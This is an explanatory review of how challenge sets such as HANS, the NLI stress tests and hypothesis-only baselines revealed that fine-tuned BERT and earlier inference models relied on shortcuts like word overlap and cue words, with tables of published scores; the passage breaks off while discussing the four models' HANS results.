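# Challenge Sets That Exposed Shortcuts in Fine-Tuned BERT Models

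## Fine-tuned BERT, textual inference and the logic of a challenge set

BERT, released by Google researchers in October 2018, is a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text by predicting missing words. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on labelled examples, turns it into a classifier for a particular task. BERT classifiers soon held the best scores on eleven standard tests of language processing. Other researchers then found that some of these classifiers relied on shortcuts, decision rules that score well on data like the training data but fail where the intended rule would succeed. Much of the evidence came from challenge sets, test sets made of examples on which a suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

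*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured the gap between BERT and people on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. On the two test sets of MNLI, a large dataset of textual inference, the majority vote of five crowdworkers matched the official label 92.0% and 92.8% of the time. The larger of the two BERT models reached 86.7% and 85.9%. On another task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat the crowdworkers by almost nine points. The comparison favours BERT because the workers practised on 20 examples per task, while BERT trained on about 393,000 for MNLI alone. When Nangia and Bowman cut that number to 500, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to about 62%. Its near-human score depended on training on many examples from one dataset, so it matters what BERT learned from them.

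### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. Pretraining, the first stage, uses 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). BERT trains on two tasks at once using this text.

One of BERT's pretraining tasks is to restore hidden words. The program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict them from the words on both sides. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a blank 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. Blanks never occur in fine-tuning, so training on blanks alone would prepare the model for input it will not see again.

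The other exercise is next-sentence prediction, in which BERT receives two passages and judges whether the second followed the first in the original text. In half the pairs it did, as in "the man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk". In the other half, the second passage is a random one, such as a sentence about penguins being flightless birds. The finished model judges 97% to 98% of pairs correctly. A random passage is usually about a different topic, so BERT can probably get many pairs right by roughly comparing topics.

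Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. For a task about two sentences, both go in as a single sequence, with a special classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator between them. Each layer of the network (12 in the smaller model, 24 in the larger) recomputes a vector for every token using the vectors of all the others, so the two sentences influence each other throughout. At the top, only the vector at the CLS token counts. Call it C. A new linear layer with weights W turns it into one probability per label:

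p = softmax(CWᵀ)

In the smaller model C has 768 entries, so a task with three labels adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. Training adjusts these together with all 110 million pretrained weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Devlin and colleagues used three passes over the data, which takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The training signal depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on how the model arrives at it, so if a crude rule already gives the right label for most training examples, training does little to replace it.

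### Inference between sentences

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding how a first sentence (the premise) bears on a second (the hypothesis). The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the label is "neutral". McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give one example of each from MNLI:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
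|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | neutral |

The task appeals to researchers because it isolates sentence meaning. To do it properly, a system must handle negation, quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity, but it only has to output one of three labels.

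Neural networks need far more examples than experts can write, so the large datasets came from crowdworkers. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford dataset, SNLI. Workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, with the three labels in almost equal numbers. Because both captions in a pair described the same photo, it was largely clear that they referred to the same things. Without that shared reference, it is hard to label a pair such as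 "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" and "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean", which contradict each other only if they are about the same boat.

Captions are also short, concrete and rather alike, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. The result was MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset. With almost the same prompt as before, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. For the test examples, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority vote determined the label. All 392,702 training pairs come from five of the genres. The "matched" test set uses the same five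 and the "mismatched" set uses the other five, so MNLI has two scores.

### Why a held-out test set misses shortcuts

Researchers usually test a classifier on examples that they kept out of training. The test is in-distribution if these examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. An in-distribution test detects a model that has merely memorized its training examples, because memorization doesn't help with new ones, but it does not detect a model that relies on a shortcut.

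The three pairs in the table show why. A rule could answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a word like "never", and "neutral" otherwise. It would get all three right without using any information about who turned to whom. How well it does on the rest of the dataset depends on how the crowdworkers wrote. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains that a worker who needs a false sentence can negate the premise, and has much less reason to use "not" when writing a true one, so the word comes to predict contradiction. A random split then carries that correlation into both the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same criticism of the 80/20 splits that researchers use for detectors of fake news and sarcasm.

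Such a test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only on examples where the two give different answers. If they differ on a share *d* of the examples, the accuracies of a model that follows the shortcut and a model that follows the rule can differ by at most *d*. For example, if they differ on 3% of pairs, the two models score within three points of each other. People disagree with the official MNLI labels on more than 3% of pairs.

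The mismatched test set takes its premises from genres new to the model, but its hypotheses still come from crowdworkers who answered much the same prompt and have the same writing habits. BERT's similar scores on the matched and mismatched sets, less than a point apart, therefore cannot show that it has avoided shortcuts based on those habits.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the general problem its usual name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder testing conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops to guessing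 when the shapes move, because it has learned position. Classifying by shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the data gave the network no reason to use shape as the experimenters intended.

Psychologists had met the same problem long before in a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907, Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary movements of the person asking, and that he failed when he could not see that person or when the person did not know the answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) uses "Clever Hans effect" for any case in which a model gets its answers from accidental correlations in a dataset. Benjamin Heinzerling's 2019 essay in The Gradient, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, applied the comparison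 to BERT.

### Making the two rules disagree

Pfungst got his result by arranging situations in which doing arithmetic and watching the questioner would lead to different answers. A challenge set does the same with text. The researcher defines a shortcut precisely enough to work out its answer for any input, then finds or writes inputs on which that answer is wrong. The researcher then compares the model's accuracy on these inputs with its accuracy on similar inputs where the shortcut is right.

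McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate the logic of a challenge set with sentences about a judge and an actor. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a model that treats such overlap as entailment gets only the first pair right. A model that identifies who paid whom gets both right.

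The easy pairs matter as much as the hard ones, because a model that failed on both might be struggling with unfamiliar vocabulary or the passive voice in general, and overlap would be a poor explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a similar contrast to screen for shortcuts automatically. They take examples in which a suspected cue points to the wrong label and check whether the model predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Because a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, they also test the effect of removing a feature. For example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI. To find out whether BERT relies on such a feature, they edit it out of the sentence, keep the meaning relation the same, and check whether the prediction changes.

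*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, traces challenge sets to the "test suites" of the 1990s, many of them for machine translation, which gave researchers control over phenomena that are rare in ordinary text. A challenge set over-represents difficult cases on purpose, so a score of 20% on one does not mean that the model will be wrong four times in five in ordinary use. A low score also does not show whether the model or its training data is at fault. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes checking this by training the model a little further on a few of the challenge examples. If the model recovers without getting worse on the original test, the original data probably lacked variety, and if it still fails, the weakness is in the model.

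### Reading the scores

Suppose a challenge set has 200 sentence pairs, all with complete word overlap. In 100 the correct answer is "entailment" and in 100 it is "non-entailment", a label that covers both neutral and contradiction. Four imaginary models take the test:

| Model | Correct on the 100 entailment pairs | Correct on the 100 non-entailment pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100 | 0 | 50% |
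| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Uses overlap on four pairs in five, the intended rule on the rest | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Always uses the intended rule | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from a coin flip, and it ranks a model that mostly uses the shortcut above both. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately for each correct label, or at least for the pairs where the shortcut works and the pairs where it fails.

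Once the results are split, a very low score is more informative than a middling one. Random guessing on a two-way question gets about half the answers right, so getting nearly all of them wrong requires a consistent tendency toward the wrong answer. The chance of guessing 10 or fewer correctly out of 100 is roughly 1.5 in 10¹⁷, so luck is not a serious explanation. A blanket preference for "entailment" would explain such a score, and the challenge set alone cannot rule it out, because on pairs with complete overlap that preference and the overlap shortcut produce identical answers. The ordinary MNLI test can rule it out, since always giving the same label scores about 36% and BERT scores above 80%, so its answers must depend on something in the sentences.

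When McCoy and colleagues ran such a test, called HANS, on BERT and three other models, accuracy was under 10% on most types of pairs where the shortcut fails. A score at chance is harder to interpret. BERT's accuracy on a test of argument reasoning fell to chance after researchers rebalanced the test so that words like "not" no longer predicted the answer. BERT could have depended on those words, or the altered examples could have confused it, and distinguishing these explanations takes further experiments.

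## Cue words in inference data

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one of them should have little information for predicting the label. In 2018 several groups tested this by training classifiers on only the hypotheses and their labels. They compared the accuracy of these classifiers, called hypothesis-only baselines, with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy from giving every example the most common label.

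Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI test hypotheses, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, which contains genres absent from the training data. The baselines are 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Since fastText's accuracy was less than two points lower on the new genres, it probably learned mostly from the workers' habits and little from the subject matter.

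Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They used InferSent, a recurrent neural network that was competitive on SNLI at the time. The MNLI figures below are for the development set because the test labels were not public.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority class |
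|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, matched | Crowdworkers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic paraphrase | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rule-based edits | 56.9% | 56.9% |
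| DPR | Pronouns replaced by nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

Gains over the majority class were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. In other datasets, the labels were predictable for other reasons. In FN+, the paraphrasing program often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", and these usually did not follow from the premise. In SPR, the classifier could use general knowledge. It correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. Such knowledge is a legitimate part of understanding language, even if it makes the premise unnecessary.

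### How workers' habits become cues

Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns in SNLI and MNLI "annotation artifacts" and traced them to habits that let workers write their three sentences quickly. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", SNLI has these hypotheses:

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the description vaguer |
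| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a plausible detail |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something |

In SNLI, generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" predict entailment. Neutral hypotheses often contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", or reasons that begin with "because". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" and "never", but also "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity in a photo. "Cat" is another cue for contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examined word pairs in SNLI and found that every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction.

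SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns, since the sample answers about two dogs included generic words ("animals outdoors") and an added purpose ("to catch a stick"). Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise, which contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs.

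An individual example can contain these cue words and still be labeled correctly. "The man is sleeping" does contradict "The man is running", for instance. The problem is how often each word appears with each label.

### Ranking the cue words

To find the strongest cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of each word and label. PMI compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

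PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

Dividing p(word, class) by p(word) gives the share of the word's uses that have the label. PMI is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the label's share of the whole dataset. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, and 88% of those uses are in contradictions. About a third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions, so the ratio is 0.88 / 0.333 = 2.64, and the PMI, using the natural logarithm, is 0.97. PMI would be 0 for a word unrelated to the label, with a ratio of 1, and 1.10 for a word that occurs only in contradictions, with a ratio of 3.

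The raw formula scores rare words too highly. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, also gets a PMI of 1.10 and would rank above "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. "Sleeping" has about 95 uses in contradictions and 13 elsewhere. Adding 100 for each of the three labels brings its count in contradictions to 195 out of 408 and lowers its PMI to 0.36. The word that occurs once now has a count of 101 out of 301, and its PMI falls below 0.01.

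A word can have a high PMI with a label and still appear in few examples. None of the top five contradiction words in MNLI occurs in more than 7.6% of the contradictory training hypotheses, so fastText must have combined many cues to reach 54%. Later work on argument reasoning separately measures how reliable a cue is (productivity) and the share of examples it applies to (coverage).

### Easy and hard examples

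Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Examples that fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone went into the "easy" part, and the rest into the "hard" part. They then trained three strong NLI models, all older than BERT, on both sentences in the usual way, and scored them on each part.

| Model | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MNLI matched: all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
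| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

BERT also does worse on hard examples, though the drop is smaller. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), the smaller BERT model scores 84.3% on ordinary matched MNLI examples and 76.8% on hard ones. On mismatched examples, its score falls from 84.7% to 75.9% on the hard ones.

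Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts, but the split between easy and hard examples is not enough to establish this. A model that reproduced fastText's answers would get every easy example right and every hard one wrong. DIIN got 72.7% of the hard SNLI examples right, so it must have used the premise in many of them. Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. Obvious contradictions with "nobody" are mostly in the easy part, which probably leaves the hard part with more pairs that any reader would find difficult.

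### Does a model that sees both sentences use the cues?

If a baseline succeeds without the premise, the data contains a cue, but models that see both sentences may not use it (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to test those models too.

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) deleted the premises from MNLI's development set and tested a BERT model fine-tuned on complete pairs on the remaining hypotheses. Its accuracy was 35.5%, about the majority-class rate, and they inferred that BERT had learned to relate the premise to the hypothesis. But the fine-tuning data had no empty premises, so BERT may have given nearly every example the same label because the input was unfamiliar.

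*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced SNLI premises with uninformative ones, so that the model still received two sentences. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, then followed the cue words in the hypotheses, scoring 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones and below chance on the hard ones.

An informative premise can override cue words in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premises so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa still used the new premises, even though it was trained on standard data containing the cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on one part of the input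 varies by task and dataset. These findings are compatible with the 23-point gap. RoBERTa seems to have learned both the cues and the relation between the sentences, with the premise determining how much the cues affect its predictions.

### Appending "and true is true"

Another approach is to alter ordinary examples without changing their correct labels. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first analyzed 100 mistakes made by the best MNLI model of its type. They attributed 29% to word overlap between the sentences and 13% to negation, where "no" or "not" led the model to predict "contradiction". They then built stress tests for these and other weaknesses.

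Three of the tests add a phrase that is always true. Since "he ran and true is true" holds exactly when "he ran" does, the label stays the same. The overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the proportion of words it shares with the premise. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The phrases are odd, but people's labels on the overlap test still agreed with the original ones 91% of the time.

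All six models that Naik and colleagues tested predate BERT. Aspillaga and colleagues later gave the same tests to the larger BERT model. These are the scores on the matched genres, along with three tests that use antonyms, numbers and misspellings:

| Test | Six earlier models | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary development set | 63.5–74.2% | 86.0% |
| Overlap | 47.2–58.3% | 61.2% |
| Negation | 39.5–52.4% | 57.3% |
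| Length | 48.0–63.7% | 83.7% |
| Antonyms | 6.3–36.4% | 64.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 21.2–31.3% | 56.8% |
| Spelling errors | 51.1–68.3% | 79.5% |

BERT beat the best earlier model on every test, and the longer premises hardly affected it. But adding four irrelevant words to the end of the hypothesis lowered its score by about 25 points, and the version with "not" lowered it by nearly 29.

Most of BERT's errors on the negation test were entailments that it labelled neutral, which suggests that it does not treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. A model with that habit should call more pairs contradictions. Naik and colleagues found no such increase in the earlier models, which gave more wrong "neutral" answers instead. They attributed this to the lower word overlap, but another of Aspillaga and colleagues' results does not fit that explanation well. Adding "and true is true" once to the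 hypothesis lowered the accuracy of XLNet, a similar model, by about 20 points, but repeating the phrase restored most of the loss, even though every repetition lowers the overlap further.

As a control, *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tested a classifier designed to rely on word overlap and negation words. Its accuracy did not fall much on the stress tests, so the phrases in them probably disturb models in some other way. The negation test uses only one negation word, "not", so *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) added "no", "any", "never" and "anything" to its own tests. The stress tests show that BERT is fragile, but they don't identify the shortcut responsible.

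### Changing a single word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) avoided odd phrases. They used a program to make each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", while "very sad" entails "very unhappy". The replacement words all occur in SNLI's training data, so none was new to the models. No crowdworker composed the hypotheses, so models could not infer the labels from writing habits. A model that relied on word overlap would answer "entailment" almost every time.

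Crowdworkers checked the resulting 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1% on the new set, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, but the models did much worse on the new set. When trained only on SNLI, ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6% and Decomposable Attention from 84.7% to 51.9%. KIM, a version of ESIM that uses the lexical database WordNet, fell only about five points, to 83.5%.

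ESIM's errors suggest that it had learned particular word pairs. Its accuracy was 40.2% when the two swapped words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, 70.6% after one to four such appearances, and 98.5% after at least 100.

In this set, 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any of these models. The low scores still mean that the models missed many plain contradictions, but a high score could come from nothing more than a bias toward that label.

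BERT scored higher than a model relying on that preference would. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) measured 92.2% for the smaller BERT model and 94.2% for the larger, level with the human estimate. Part of the difference comes from training their BERT models on MNLI, since adding MNLI to ESIM's training data raised ESIM's score to 74.9%. Chien and Kalita credit most of BERT's advantage to pretraining, which exposes a model to far more uses of "saxophone" and "guitar" than SNLI could. BERT had largely overcome this weakness, though an irrelevant phrase could still mislead it.

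### Can filtering remove the cues?

Gururangan and colleagues doubted that dataset builders could get rid of cues by deleting the easy examples that a simple classifier can find. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a new cue.

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) thoroughly filtered a new dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under instructions that banned contradictions by simple negation, hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and large differences in length. Two classifiers, one that used word counts and one based on DeBERTa, a strong language model, then labeled each pair. Pairs passed only if both classifiers got them wrong, and GPT-5.2 rewrote the others for further rounds. In the first round, 492 of 23,712 samples passed.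 These formed the "normal" set, and rewritten samples that passed in later rounds formed the "hard" set.

Chomphooyod and colleagues then checked how well two crude rules could still predict the labels. They report F1, which combines precision and recall, as an average across the labels weighted by each label's frequency.

| Rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from word overlap | 56.95 | 54.09 | 39.66 |
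| Guess from hypothesis length | 51.02 | 39.02 | 54.04 |

Filtering weakened the length cue in the normal set but barely changed the overlap cue. In the hard set, it weakened the overlap cue but left length slightly more useful than before any filtering. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the hard set's excess of entailments, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with their statement that they found no patterns a model could use as a shortcut.

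They also ran a hypothesis-only test, on which two Gemma language models scored between 21 and 29, below the 33.3 that they give for random guessing. But they prompted these models without training them on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so the models could not learn its cues. A score below 33.3 is also not unusual, because giving every example the same label in a balanced three-way test produces an F1 of about 17. Even if a trained baseline failed, that would not prove a dataset free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some simple patterns, such as word overlap, are visible only when a model has both sentences.

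Some debiasing methods take the less drastic option of keeping the easy examples and using a hypothesis-only model's confidence to weight each one in training. Phan (2026), in *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, a January preprint, argues that this confidence does not cleanly separate shortcuts from legitimate signals. Phan trained ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, on SNLI and reports 89.40% accuracy from hypotheses alone, against 89.69% from both sentences. The hypothesis-only figure is hard to believe because it is 20 points above the 2018 results and higher than Glockner and colleagues' estimate for people who could read the premise. An error in the experiment, such as premises reaching the hypothesis-only model, seems more likely than hypotheses revealing that much about the labels. The debiasing result is also weak evidence, since the method raised the number of contradictions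 mislabelled as neutral only from 231 to 240.

Phan's conclusion has better support in the 2018 papers. The SPR classifier could be confident that experts are sentient because experts are in fact sentient. The word "animal" predicts entailment in SNLI partly because workers liked generic words and partly because dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues warned that a model trained without such examples might not learn that dogs are animals. A hypothesis-only model's confidence score combines both reasons in one number.

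## HANS: word overlap and sentence structure

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment. McCoy and colleagues tested for that shortcut and two narrower versions of it, calling all three "heuristics". Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

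### Three nested heuristics

A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that appear in the premise as an unbroken string of words. The constituent heuristic also requires that string to be a complete unit in the premise's parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases and clauses.

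Adjacent words do not always form a grammatical unit. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but are not a clause, because "near the lawyer" describes the senator, who danced. In "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", the words "the actor slept" are a complete clause.

| Heuristic | A pair where it succeeds | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
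| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

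Every complete unit of a parse tree is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that uses lexical overlap fails on all three pairs in the right-hand column, while one that uses only the constituent heuristic fails on the pair about the sleeping actor but may get the other two right. Testing the heuristics separately can give some idea of how broad a model's rule is.

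### Why MNLI invites the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs that the heuristics apply to and counted how often the correct label was "entailment". The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | How often the heuristic is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
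| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

For lexical overlap, the calculation is 2,158 / (2,158 + 261) = 0.892. Each row includes the cases in the rows below it. Without the subsequence cases, the lexical overlap row would have 884 supporting and 189 contradicting cases, and the heuristic would be right 82% of the time. The heuristic is less reliable when the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, but it is still right about as often as BERT is on MNLI as a whole.

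The 261 contradicting cases are also very rare, making up only 0.07% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. With a common batch size of 32, one appears about once every 47 training steps. A model that used the lexical overlap heuristic but otherwise labelled every pair correctly would lose only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on the training set, so fine-tuning does very little to replace the heuristic with something better.

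Even those 261 cases are weaker evidence against the heuristic than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when a negation disappears and relying on overlap otherwise. That leaves 128 cases, about one in 3,000 training pairs. Some of these do require attention to sentence structure. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

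The imbalance probably comes from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers reused the premise's words to save effort when writing entailed sentences. Because MNLI covers several genres, McCoy and colleagues expected other crowdsourced datasets to have the same problem. Gururangan and colleagues found it in SNLI, where complete overlap is far more common in entailments than in other pairs.

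### How HANS was built

McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", producing pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has ten templates, five for pairs where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 10,000 pairs per heuristic.

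Because the heuristics are nested, McCoy and colleagues kept their examples separate by placing each pair under the narrowest heuristic that covers it. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap set is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence set is a complete grammatical unit of its premise.

Templates also let McCoy and colleagues block some other ways of getting the right answer. If the set had paired the premise "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could have rejected the hypothesis because books do not read. They therefore started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every verb that takes one. They added other words for particular templates and checked those by hand.

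McCoy and colleagues also checked the verbs, using only those that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the relevant patterns. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only work this out if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed". A model trained only on sentences like "I believed the man" could fail because it had never seen the verb used that way.

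HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" doesn't specify whether the actor helped the judge, which makes "The actor helped the judge" neutral. But most readers would infer from the premise that the actor did not, which makes it closer to a contradiction. The models still chose among MNLI's three labels, and McCoy and colleagues counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

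Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" should help a model on the pairs where the heuristics fail, because a model that picked among the three original labels at random would answer "non-entailment" two times in three. McCoy and colleagues set chance at 50%, the usual figure for a two-way choice. They also tried adding the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction", and retraining the models with those labels already merged. Neither change made much difference.

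### What the four models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise to words in the hypothesis and ignores their order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence and combines the words phrase by phrase. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT, the only one of the four with large-scale pretraining.

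| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent | HANS, non-entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

The models average between 50% and 55% over all 30,000 pairs, close to what guessing would give. When the pairs are split by correct label, the models score close to 100% where the heuristics are right and close to zero where the heuristics are wrong.

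DA could not have done much better, because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". ESIM has access to word order but scored nearly the same as DA.

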